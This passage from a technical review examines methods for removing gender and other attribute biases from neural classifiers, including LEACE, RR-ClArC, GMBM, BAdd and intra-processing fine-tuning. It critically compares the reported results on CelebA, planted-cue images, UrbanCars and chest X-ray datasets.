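A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows why the whitening helps. Let a₁ be 1 or −1 at random, let z be 1 for men and −1 for women, and let a₂ = a₁ + z. Setting a₂ to zero would hide gender, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces a₂ with a₁. This hides gender equally well with a mean squared change of only 1, because LEACE uses a₁ to restore the part of a₂ that is unrelated to gender.

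The formula also implies that, for a yes-or-no attribute, the direction LEACE maps to zero is the signal-CAV, h. The activations a and a + th therefore become identical after erasure for any t, so every head, even a nonlinear one, gives the same output for both. A gradient penalty can't guarantee this. But the network has to apply the erasure every time it runs, and the guarantee again covers only shifts along h.

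Linear guardedness doesn't stop nonlinear probes from recovering gender. Suppose an activation is 2 for half of the men, −2 for the other half, and 0 for every woman. Both genders average 0, so the activation is linearly guarded, but a probe that squares it can identify everyone's gender. With equal numbers of men and women, even guessing "man" whenever the activation exceeds 1 is right 75% of the time, whereas a logistic regression fitted to the same data would give everyone a 50% probability of being a man. This cut-off is compatible with linear guardedness because the definition concerns the loss, not accuracy or ranking.

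A head with hidden layers is a nonlinear reader. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all nonlinear readers without damaging useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

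LEACE can also leave a difference between the group averages on new data, because it estimates those averages from a sample and matches them exactly only on that sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the squared difference is roughly proportional to the number of activations divided by the number of examples. The estimate is worse when a group is rare.

Equal averages don't imply equal error rates either. Belrose and colleagues used BERT to predict professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from the activations without refitting the classifier lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and lowered the typical gap in true positive rates between genders from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

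### When the attribute is associated with the task

Linear guardedness applies to the whole population, and He and colleagues proved that this creates a conflict whenever the attribute is associated with the task. Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

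Suppose a linear score averages 1 for X-rays with a collapsed lung and 0 for those without, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for the rest, a difference of 0.77. Linear guardedness requires the tube and no-tube averages to be equal, so no linear score computed from guarded activations can meet this description. More generally, if a score averages g₁ with a collapsed lung and g₀ without one, regardless of the tube, the tube and no-tube averages differ by 0.77 × (g₁ − g₀). Guardedness therefore requires g₁ = g₀, which means the average score doesn't distinguish the diagnoses.

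A linear score can keep its signal only by treating people with the same diagnosis differently. One solution is to lower the score by 0.77 whenever there is a tube:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Tube | 0.23 | −0.77 | 0.11 |

The averages now match, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to help guess whether there is a tube. The theorem shows that this conditional leakage is unavoidable. If the task and attribute are associated and the activations keep a linear task signal, a linear model can extract some information about the attribute from them in the whole population, among examples with the same label, or both.

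The table also shows that the erasure makes treated collapsed lungs harder to distinguish from healthy lungs without a tube. The difference between their scores falls from 1 to 0.23. Suppose the scores in each cell follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score would then rank a collapsed lung above a healthy one 92% of the time when both patients have a tube or neither does, but only 63% of the time when only the patient with the collapsed lung has one. Those harder pairs make up 39% of all comparisons between a collapsed and a healthy lung. The opposite pairs, in which only the healthy patient has a tube, become easier to rank but make up less than 1%.

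The same conflict appears in the activations themselves. Their covariance with the attribute has two parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within each label + covariance due to the label

Global erasure sets the left side to zero. If the label still shifts the average activations and is associated with the attribute, the last term isn't zero, so the covariance within the labels has to cancel it. He et al. show that this also applies to SPLINCE, an eraser meant to preserve the task signal, because the conflict comes from the goal and not from the eraser's formula.

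Stronger erasure doesn't help. The second part of the theorem replaces equal averages with full independence, which would also stop nonlinear readers, and reaches the same conclusion. Only the linear version is new, since the second part restates the known conflict between hiding an attribute and equalising error rates, which the hair table illustrated earlier.

A balanced dataset is not enough either. The earlier network was right about every woman and wrong about every man, so its output did not reveal gender on its own but did when combined with the person's actual hair colour.

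He and colleagues therefore propose a different goal. Their method, TC-LEACE, removes the differences between group averages within each label but keeps the association due to the label itself. This makes the ideal score of 1 and 0 possible again, with its difference of 0.77 between the groups. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on what the developer wants to hide. A hospital that shares a diagnosis already reveals something about treatment, but an employer may not want a score that differs by gender at all.

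The theorem is also relevant to gradient penalties. A linear head with no slope along the gender signal-CAV gives both genders the same average logit, so the same choice applies to its score. A penalty on the collar direction alone doesn't equalise the averages, so the conflict doesn't arise.

### How strong bias limits information

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, derived a limit that involves the strength of the bias in the data. It uses two quantities from information theory. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about one thing that remains when somebody already knows another. The bound is

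I(activations; label) ≤ I(activations; attribute) + H(label | attribute)

The left side is the information available to any head, linear or not, for predicting the label. The activations can't contain more information about the label alone than about the label and the attribute together. The joint information is what they reveal about the attribute plus what they reveal about the label among people with the same attribute. The second term can't exceed the uncertainty about the label among those people, which gives the bound.

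When the bias is strong, the attribute nearly determines the label and the last term is small. If a method removes all information about the attribute, little information remains for predicting the label. In the extreme case, where every woman is blond and no man is, removing all information about gender also removes all information about hair colour.

The bound is much weaker at ordinary levels of bias. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the uncertainty about whether someone is blond is about 0.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Li and colleagues calculate that 0.36 nats of it remain once gender is known. Activations with no trace of gender could therefore keep up to 86% of the information about hair colour. In a dataset with equal numbers of women and men, where 95% of the women and 5% of the men were blond, the limit would be 29%.

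The real limit can be stricter than the bound. In that last example, an output that is independent of gender must be "blond" for the same share r of women and men. It can be correct for at most r + 0.05 of the women and 1.05 − r of the men, so its average accuracy can't exceed 55%.

But these limits apply only to data with the same bias. A network that used only hair would classify everyone correctly and still fail to remove gender by this definition, because hair colour predicts gender in such data. On photographs with equal numbers in all four groups, the same network's activations need not reveal gender. The bound therefore limits attempts to hide an attribute in biased data, but it doesn't prevent a developer from making the output ignore collars.

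Strong bias causes a more practical problem for any method that relies on the training labels. If the data contain no blond men and no dark-haired women, a hair detector and a gender detector fit the labels equally well. To favour the hair detector, the developer has to use outside information, such as photographs labelled for collars. Li and colleagues suggest using external unlabelled data.

Li and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation better than they fit the bound. They deleted every bias-conflicting photograph from CelebA's training set, then trained an ordinary network and networks using six bias-removal methods, none of which penalises gradients along a bias direction. On a balanced test set, the ordinary network was 66.1% accurate and the others ranged from 63.2% to 66.8%. The ordinary network's activations contained an estimated 0.57 nats of information about gender, and the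 others' contained 0.55 to 0.57. With that much information, the bound allowed nearly perfect prediction, so it can't explain the low accuracy. The differences in information are no larger than the variation between runs, although Li and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and hidden gender information in these figures.

They found the same decline on coloured digits. Earlier studies had used colour variances of 0.02 to 0.05 for each digit, where the methods worked well. Below 0.02, colour predicts the digit more reliably, and every method eventually did no better than ordinary training.

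### Which meaning of "removed" each result addresses

| Result | Output stops responding | Attribute becomes unreadable | Errors become equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero sensitivity, linear head | Yes, along h | No | No |
| Zero sensitivity, nonlinear head | Only for small shifts | No | No |
| LEACE | Yes, along the erased direction | To linear readers, on the fitting data | No |
| Theorem of He and colleagues | Not addressed | Possible, but at a cost to the task or within labels | In conflict with unreadability |
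| Bound of Li and colleagues | Not addressed | Costly when bias is strong | Not addressed |

The last column contains no guarantee. TC-LEACE comes closest because, among people with the same label, it gives each attribute group the same average linear score. But each decision depends on whether a score crosses a threshold, and scores in two groups with the same average can cross it at very different rates.

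## Image experiments in which the bias is known

The guarantees for linear heads don't carry over to deep networks, so researchers test gradient suppression on images whose bias they already know. They can, for example, plant a cue by stamping a time on photographs of one kind of fish. They can then give the repaired network the same photograph with and without the stamp, and attribute any change in its answer to the stamp.

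The alternative is to use a labelled cue already present in a dataset, such as a collar. The dataset has no matching photographs of the same people without collars, so researchers have to compare photographs of different people, who also differ in hair length, beards and age. If the repaired network correctly classifies more blond people in collars, it may have stopped responding to collars, it may have stopped responding to beards, or it may be labelling more people blond overall.

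Planted cues allow cleaner comparisons but are less realistic. A timestamp is unrelated to the rest of the picture, whereas collars tend to appear with other signs of gender. A method's success in removing a timestamp is therefore weak evidence that it could remove gender.

### A brightness shift, a hidden message and a timestamp

Dreyer and colleagues planted cues in three datasets to test RR-ClArC, their penalty on the sensitivity of the logits. In the first, networks estimate a child's age band from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers brightened 20% of the X-rays in one of the five bands, moving every pixel value 30% of the way to white. In the second, networks sort skin photographs into eight kinds of lesion. The researchers made a barely visible change to 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images, overwriting the lowest two or three bits of each pixel value with a text message.

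The third cue was the timestamp on half of the tench photographs in ImageNet. To make the networks more sensitive to this cue, 0.1% of the images from all classes were also stamped and relabelled as tench. These networks learned partly from false labels, which is not how most real biases arise.

For the biased test set, they added the cue to every test image. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

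| Images | Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | With cue, before | With cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | VGG-16 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
| Hands | ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 46.3 | 74.2 |
| Hands | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 44.3 | 70.3 |
| Skin | VGG-16 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 57.0 |
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 71.2 |
| Skin | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 75.6 |
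| Everyday | VGG-16 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 43.5 | 62.6 |
| Everyday | ResNet-18 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 64.0 |
| Everyday | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 53.2 | 70.8 |

RR-ClArC improved accuracy on images with the cue in all nine cases, by 11 to 28 points. Extra training doesn't explain the gains, because the "before" networks had ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, as many as the repaired ones. Accuracy on clean everyday photographs fell by almost nothing, but the EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on clean skin photographs and the ResNet-18 lost 4.0 on clean X-rays. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss, because the bias direction may overlap with useful features, which the penalty then suppresses too.

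A network that ignored the cue would be about equally accurate on the same images with and without it. By that test, the VGG-16 on hands is almost fully repaired, since its shortfall in accuracy on images with the cue fell from 29.0 points to 1.1. On skin, the shortfall only fell from 41.3 points to 17.3. The ResNet-18 on hands ended up 3.1 points more accurate on the brightened X-rays than on the clean ones, so it may still respond to brightness, although the standard error of each figure is over a point.

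Damage to the image may also cause part of a shortfall. A timestamp covers some of the picture, and a hidden message destroys fine detail. A network trained on unaltered images would show how much this damage matters, but the comparison doesn't include one.

RR-ClArC was the most accurate method on images with the cue in eight of the nine cases and tied for first in the other. Right for the Right Reasons, the older penalty on marked pixels, did not improve the accuracy of the VGG-16 on brightened X-rays, because the mark had to cover the whole image. The methods that change the activations were often close behind RR-ClArC. On the same X-rays, removing the bias direction while the network was in use gave 77.4% accuracy, against 77.7% for RR-ClArC. But removing the direction this way was unreliable, and it cut the EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%.

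The choice of direction also affected accuracy. With a VGG-16, the signal-CAV gave higher accuracy on all three planted cues than CAVs from classifier weights, which is consistent with the poorer alignment of the classifier-weight CAVs.

### What a TCAV score leaves out

Dreyer and colleagues also used the TCAV score, the share of images with the cue for which the sensitivity is positive, to check whether the networks still responded to the bias direction. If a penalty has worked, only small, haphazard sensitivities remain. These should be positive about as often as negative, so the ideal score is 0.5. But the score ignores the size of the sensitivities. A network with a sensitivity of 0.001 on every image scores 1, while a network with +3 on half of the images and −3 on the other half scores 0.5. By this definition, a network with a sensitivity of exactly zero on every image would score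 0, the same as a network whose sensitivity is always negative.

On the skin photographs, the TCAV score alone understates the effect of the repair. The ResNet-18's score fell only from 1.00 to 0.76, but the average size of its sensitivity fell by almost 99%. The score stayed high because the remaining sensitivity, though tiny, was still mostly positive.

On the same photographs, the hidden message still lowered the VGG-16's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 7.3 for the ResNet-18, even though the VGG-16 looked better on both measures. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.49, almost exactly the ideal, and the average size of its sensitivity fell by 97%. A developer who relied on TCAV would have wrongly concluded that the VGG-16 was the better repaired network.

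One possible reason is that a CAV describes the average shift that a message causes, and the shift in an individual image can point in a different direction. Another is that the VGG-16's head has hidden layers, so its output can be flat at the training images and still change a lot when the whole message appears. Image damage is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the messages in the VGG-16's and ResNet-18's images overwrote the same number of bits. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that a small slope along the estimated direction is not enough.

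Heatmaps can also understate the effect of a repair. The repair cut the ResNet-18's shortfall in accuracy on stamped photographs from 13.8 points to 2.5, but the share of the evidence for its answers that heatmaps attributed to the timestamp fell only from 13.4% to 10.1%. The accuracy figures are the better guide here because they compare the same photographs with and without the stamp.

### The collar

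The collar in CelebA is the only natural cue in these experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent on photographs with a collar:

| Network | Before | Right for the Right Reasons | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 77.6 |

Both methods helped a great deal, but RR-ClArC did only slightly better than the older one. For the VGG-16 and the ResNet-18, the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Because people can mark a collar in an image, working with activations loses its main advantage here. On clean photographs, RR-ClArC lowered the VGG-16's score by 0.1 points, the ResNet-18's by 1.0 and the EfficientNet-B0's by 4.6.

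The repaired ResNet-18 was still 20.5 points less accurate on photographs with a collar than on the clean test set, even though its average sensitivity to the collar direction had fallen by 98%. With a planted cue, that difference would mostly measure the cue's remaining effect. Here it could also arise because the network uses other signs of gender, or because hair colour is harder to see on people who wear collars. Dreyer and colleagues had no photographs of the same people without collars to distinguish between these explanations.

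A much simpler intervention, changing one weight in the last layer of a ResNet-50, also does well on CelebA. In *Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization with Single-Weight Fictitious Class Unlearning* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), it raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 48.8% to 84.9%, while average accuracy fell from about 96% to 90%.

To find the weight, they copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the misleading feature. They then look for the connection that contributes most to recognising it, using both activations and gradients, and edit the same connection in the original network:

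new weight = r × [−(|w|² − w_j² + 1) / w_j] + (1 − r) × w_j

Here w is the list of weights for a class, w_j is the weight to edit, and r sets the strength of the edit. At r = 1, the class's new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one. For example, if the weights are 1 and 0.5, editing the first changes it to −1.25 at r = 1 and to −0.46 at r = 0.65, the setting for CelebA.

The edit can therefore reverse a weight instead of removing it. At r = 0.65, it changes the sign of any weight smaller than about 1.36. The reversed weights may offset the network's other gender cues on average without making it ignore any of them. The edit may also act partly like a lower threshold for "blond", which can raise worst-group accuracy without reducing the network's reliance on gender. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and the same problem applies to the gains that Vitry and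 colleagues got on CelebA by subtracting concepts.

Hakemi and colleagues found that suppressing the feature more strongly makes worst-group accuracy fall again, because a different group becomes the worst. They chose the r that gave the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Calculating that gap requires group labels, although they describe their method as needing none.

### Digits with two misleading colours

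To test GMBM with planted cues, Dwivedi and colleagues used handwritten digits in which both the digit's colour and the background colour usually match the digit. In the test set, every colour is equally common for every digit, and they call accuracy on this set "unbiased accuracy". The table gives it in per cent for three strengths of the training correlation:

| Method | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
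| GMBM | 96.1 | 91.5 | 74.6 |
| BAdd | 95.6 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| FairKL | 87.6 | 61.6 | 42.0 |
| BC-BB | 80.9 | 66.0 | 40.9 |
| FLAC | 84.4 | 63.1 | 32.4 |
| EnD | 82.5 | 57.5 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary training | 82.5 | 57.9 | 25.5 |

EnD adds a loss term that separates task-related features from bias-related ones. FLAC focuses on under-represented groups, and BC-BB and FairKL compare the features of pairs of images. BAdd, which adds bias features to the head's input during training, far outperforms all four, and GMBM improves on BAdd by a smaller margin. BAdd's accuracy at 99% had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs. Dwivedi and colleagues report no standard deviation for GMBM, so it is hard to tell how reliable its 5.1-point lead is.

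The second colour makes the problem much harder, so success with one planted cue is a poor predictor of success with two. Sarridis and colleagues also tested BAdd on digits with only a background colour. At 99% correlation, it was 98.1% accurate, compared with 69.5% with two colours. At 99.9% correlation, BAdd still reached 91.7% with one colour, while ordinary training scored 11.8%.

They also gave each digit ten different background colours, which is possible only with a planted cue, and compared the resulting activations. At 99.9% correlation, the average cosine between versions of the same digit was 0.416 after ordinary training and 0.973 with BAdd. BAdd's features change much less with colour, but a cosine this high doesn't prove that they no longer encode it. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a probe could tell them apart perfectly from the second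 number.

BAdd also worked when classifying gender from faces, with race and age as the misleading cues. The training data had a 90% correlation between gender and the cue. Accuracy on bias-conflicting faces rose from 79.1% to 93.3% for race, and from 46.5% to 73.6% for age. BAdd doesn't penalise gradients, however, so these results don't show that gradient suppression works.

### How much the gradient penalty contributes

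To isolate the gradient penalty in GMBM's second stage, one would need to run the same fine-tuning without it. The main paper has no such comparison, but the supplementary material by Dwivedi and colleagues comes close. It tests an alternative penalty at several strengths, and one of the settings is zero for both colours. That run is plain fine-tuning. The table gives unbiased accuracy on the digits in per cent:

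| Training correlation | Stage one | Plain fine-tuning afterwards | Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.6 | 95.98 | 96.1 |
| 95% | 89.0 | 91.28 | 91.5 |
| 99% | 69.5 | 70.67 | 74.6 |

At 90% and 95%, plain fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the second stage's improvement, and the penalty adds 0.1 or 0.2 points. At 99%, the penalty seems to add about 4 points, which would be a real contribution if repeated runs show the same gain.

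That last figure is uncertain. A variant that penalises gradients along a slightly different direction scored between 71.3% and 71.8% at 99%. Another table in the supplementary material lists 70.85% for a version labelled with the initials of the gradient-suppression stage, though the accompanying text describes only stage one. According to the discussion of the results, the second stage adds 2% at this strength and halves the bias measure, but the adjacent table shows a gain of 5.1 points and no change in the measure.

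Dwivedi and colleagues did not run plain fine-tuning on faces or everyday photographs. On CelebA, the second stage raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images for lipstick by 1.5 points, but without that run, nobody knows whether the gain came from the penalty or the additional training. They also did not train a probe on the final activations for any of the datasets. Their accuracy figures suggest that the network relies less on the cues, but do not show whether the cues can still be read from those activations.

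### Lipstick, make-up and household objects

On CelebA, where lipstick and heavy make-up are the labelled cues, a comparison with the original BAdd paper makes GMBM's lead less convincing. These are accuracies in per cent on bias-conflicting photographs, as each group of researchers reports them:

| Method | Lipstick, Dwivedi et al. | Lipstick, Sarridis et al. | Make-up, Dwivedi et al. | Make-up, Sarridis et al. |
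|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| EnD | 91.0 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| FLAC | 91.6 | 91.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| BAdd | 93.0 | 95.1 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| GMBM | 94.5 | – | 92.0 | – |

Dwivedi and colleagues seem to have copied their figures for EnD, FLAC, BC-BB and FairKL from Sarridis and colleagues, since the two sets are identical. For ordinary training and BAdd, Dwivedi and colleagues report figures about two points lower than Sarridis and colleagues do. BAdd beats GMBM on both cues if Sarridis and colleagues' figures are used. The two papers may have used different test photographs, so this doesn't prove that BAdd is better, but the evidence that GMBM is better is weak.

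The labelled cue, lipstick, also leaves very few photographs for the most important comparison. According to Sarridis and colleagues, 80.6% of the women in CelebA wear lipstick, but only 0.06% of the men do. Dwivedi and colleagues give 19.4% for men, which looks like 100% minus the women's figure. If 0.06% is right, their test set, 30% of about 202,600 photographs, contains fewer than 40 men with lipstick. On faces, unbiased accuracy is the average over the four combinations of gender and lipstick, so classifying one of these photographs differently changes the score by about 0.7 points or more. GMBM leads BAdd by 0.9 points on that measure.

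In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the cues were sports equipment and kitchen objects. Dwivedi and colleagues inferred each person's gender from caption words such as "man" or "girl". On images in which sports equipment was misleading, accuracy was 64.6% with ordinary training, 77.8% with BAdd and 83.9% with GMBM. For kitchen objects, ordinary training scored 67.4% and BAdd 83.05%. The table in one version of the GMBM paper lists 83.35% for GMBM, but another version lists 82.35%, and the text of both gives 82.35%. GMBM therefore probably did slightly worse than BAdd on that cue.

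### Measuring whether a network amplifies bias

Accuracy doesn't show in which direction a network errs. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore introduce Scaled Bias Amplification (SBA), which compares the network's answers with the true labels among test images that share a cue:

SBA = average of |predicted share − actual share| / √(N + ε)

The average covers all combinations of class and cue. N is the number of test images with the cue, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower SBA is better. Suppose 400 people in the test set wear lipstick and 20 of them are men, but the network labels only 8 as men. The predicted share of men is 2% and the actual share is 5%. The difference is 3 percentage points for both men and women, and dividing it by √401 gives an SBA of about 0.15.

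The published scores seem to use percentage points too. With shares between 0 and 1, the formula can't produce a score above 1, yet some of the scores are higher:

| Dataset | GMBM | BAdd | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Digits, 95% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Digits, 99% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| CelebA | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| COCO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

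GMBM reduces SBA a lot on the digits and COCO, but hardly more than BAdd does. On CelebA, it barely improves on ordinary training. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that gender probably remains entangled with make-up there. BAdd's SBA on CelebA is nearly four times that of ordinary training, although BAdd was more accurate on the bias-conflicting photographs. This may be because BAdd overcorrects and labels too many people with lipstick as men.

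SBA can also miss serious errors because it compares totals. If 90 women and 10 men wear lipstick, a network could misclassify all 10 men as women and 10 of the women as men. The totals would still match, so the SBA would be zero. The scores also depend on the size of the test set. Four times as many images with the same error rates would give about half the score, so the 0.35 on CelebA and the 0.10 on COCO aren't comparable.

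GMBM does worse on an older measure, Multi-Attribute Bias Amplification, which compares the network's answers on the test set with the proportions in the training data. Lower is again supposed to be better, but on the digits at 99%, the average was 14.5 for ordinary training, 22.8 for BAdd and 26.7 for GMBM.

This is probably a fault of the measure. Suppose that 99% of the red training images are sevens, but only 10% of the red test images are. An accurate network labels about 10% of the red test images "7", 89 points below the training figure. A network that relies entirely on colour reproduces the 99% and gets a perfect score. Dwivedi and colleagues are right that the older measure breaks down when the training and test sets differ this much. But the explanation is incomplete. By the same reasoning, GMBM should also look worse at 95%, yet it scored 12.4 there and ordinary training scored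 14.4.

### Suppressing one cue among several

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that mitigating one shortcut amplified others. The task in their dataset, UrbanCars, is to tell city cars from country cars. The images contain two planted shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, each of which matches the type of car 95% of the time.

Sarridis and colleagues compared several methods on it. The first column of figures is accuracy in per cent on a mix of images like the training set. The others show how many points accuracy drops when the background, the object or both are misleading:

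| Method | Usual mix | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Retraining the last layer | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| BAdd | 91.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

Testing one cue at a time can hide most of the problem. A network with a retrained last layer loses 10.7 points with a misleading background, 6.9 with a misleading object, and 45.2 with both. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so we can't tell which gaps a method made worse. Some methods do cope with both cues. Last Layer Ensemble, the method from the Whac-A-Mole study, edits images in a different way for each known cue, which requires first cutting the objects out of the pictures.

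An invented linear head shows how this happens. Let each feature be 1 if it points to the right answer and −1 if it points to the wrong one, and let

score = 1 × car + 2 × background + 2 × object

A positive score is correct. If only the object or only the background is misleading, the score is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the answer is still right. If both are misleading, the score is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. This head would pass both single-cue tests and misclassify every image in the combined test.

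Suppose that a gradient penalty removes the background weight. A misleading object then gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the network answers wrongly. The object gap has gone from nothing to total failure, although the object's weight hasn't changed, because the background no longer compensates for the misleading object. A larger gap after a repair therefore doesn't prove that training made the network rely more on the other cue, although training can do that too. In either case, suppressing one of several cues may make the network less accurate for some people.

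RR-ClArC's planted experiments use only one cue per dataset, so they can't detect this effect. GMBM's digits have two, but the unbiased accuracy combines all the colour combinations into a single number, so it doesn't show how penalising only one colour affects the errors from the other.

More recent tests include more cues, but *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework for comparing bias-removal methods, notes that existing implementations of bias measures often handle only one or two biases. *MAVias* (2024) uses large pretrained models to look for possible biases in each image, without a predefined list. Its evaluation covers UrbanCars and ImageNet9. On ImageNet9, where the biases are unknown, it reports accuracy gains of 5.24% to 10.21% over competing methods. Because the cues in ImageNet9 aren't labeled, these gains can't show which cues the network has stopped using.

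## Fine-tuning medical classifiers on a small dataset

A hospital that wants to repair a finished classifier may have only a few thousand labelled images of its own patients. Most methods designed for this situation measure how unequal the network's outputs or errors are on a small labelled dataset, then change the weights to reduce that inequality, without looking for a bias direction.

### Intra-processing

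Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) named this approach intra-processing in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*. An intra-processing method takes a trained network and a dataset, usually not the one the network was trained on, and returns a network with changed weights. One of their examples is a local court that licenses a model for predicting reoffending. The court has its own records but may have no legal access to the developer's data.

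They score a repaired network by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples, but the score is zero if the bias is 0.05 or more. Error rates jump as examples cross the decision threshold, so this score has no useful gradient. Two of their three methods don't need one. Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the best network. Layer-wise optimisation searches for better weights one layer at a time.

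Adversarial fine-tuning does use gradients. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the bias in a small batch of examples from the main network's activations. The main network then trains on

L = task loss × max(1, 1 + λ(|estimated bias| − 0.05 + δ))

where λ sets the strictness and δ is a safety margin. Because the two parts are multiplied, the gradient that reduces bias nearly vanishes once the network fits the repair data almost perfectly, much as GMBM's penalty does.

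Savani and colleagues tested the methods on census, bank marketing and reoffending records and on CelebA, but not on medical data. They report that intra-processing clearly outperformed methods that only adjust a model's outputs. They also concede that only their own methods could optimise the score used in the comparison.

Their most useful finding concerns stability. In the full version of the paper, they trained ten networks on each dataset, changing only the random seed:

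| Data | Attribute | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Gender | −0.082 ± 0.017 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |
| Bank marketing | Age | −0.009 ± 0.051 | 0.901 ± 0.002 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.194 ± 0.027 | 0.669 ± 0.006 |

On the bank data, the average gap is close to zero, but a single network's gap could easily be five points in either direction. A developer could therefore get a smaller gap by training several networks and keeping the least biased one. The weights that contributed most to bias also differed between seeds, so each network needs its own analysis. Keeping the bias below 0.05 was harder on the test data than on the repair data, and Savani and colleagues attribute this to having too few records.

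### Gradient descent on the gap

Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, replaced the critic with a formula. To equalise true positive rates, they use

gap = average output for sick patients in group A − average output for sick patients in group B

The outputs are probabilities, so this gap has a gradient. Training descends the gradient if the network's gap starts out positive and ascends it if the gap starts out negative. This method, called bias gradient descent/ascent, uses no task loss, unlike training with a gradient penalty. Small steps and few epochs limit the damage to accuracy. After training, the method picks the version of the network with the smallest gap in actual true positive rates among those above a minimum balanced accuracy.

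That final check is needed because the formula can give zero even when the network makes more errors on one group. Suppose two sick women have outputs of 0.6 and 0.6, and two sick men have 0.9 and 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the formula gives zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the network classifies both women as sick and only one of the men. Marcinkevičs and colleagues prove that their formula is proportional to the covariance between the output and the attribute among sick patients, and this covariance can be zero even when the output depends on the attribute.

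Their alternative is pruning. They calculate how strongly the gap responds to each unit's activation, remove the units that contribute most, and repeat. They choose the final network by the same rule.

They tested both methods on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from one American hospital. One task was to detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that includes the heart, with sex as the protected attribute. The other was to detect pneumonia, with white and Hispanic or Latino patients as the groups. They deliberately made the training sets 75% male or white, while the repair and test sets had equal groups. The table shows the size of the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for gradient descent/ascent:

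| Attribute and network | Before, test images | After, repair images | After, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, VGG-16 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sex, ResNet-18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethnicity, VGG-16 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| Ethnicity, ResNet-18 | 14 | 0 | 11 |

Pruning lowered balanced accuracy on the test images by at most two points. It nearly closed the sex gap but left ethnicity gaps of 9 and 11 points.

For ethnicity, a hospital that checked only its repair images would have concluded that the bias was gone. There were 930 of these images, so each group had roughly 230 that showed pneumonia. With a true positive rate of about 70%, the measured gap between groups has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Picking the version with the smallest measured gap then favours networks whose real gap is offset by sampling error.

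Adversarial fine-tuning overfitted far more. In the ethnicity experiments, it reached a balanced accuracy of 93% to 100% on the repair images but only 70% or 71% on the test images, where the gap was still 13 or 14 points. One would expect this from a loss that stops penalising bias once the task loss is near zero, though Marcinkevičs and colleagues attribute it to the critic's many trainable parameters.

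The small repair set may not be the whole explanation, because adversarial training from scratch also left a gap of 13 points. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that ethnicity is harder to detect from an X-ray than sex, and that self-reported ethnicity is a noisy label. Only the output adjustment of Hardt and colleagues closed the gap, and it requires each patient's ethnicity whenever the classifier is used.

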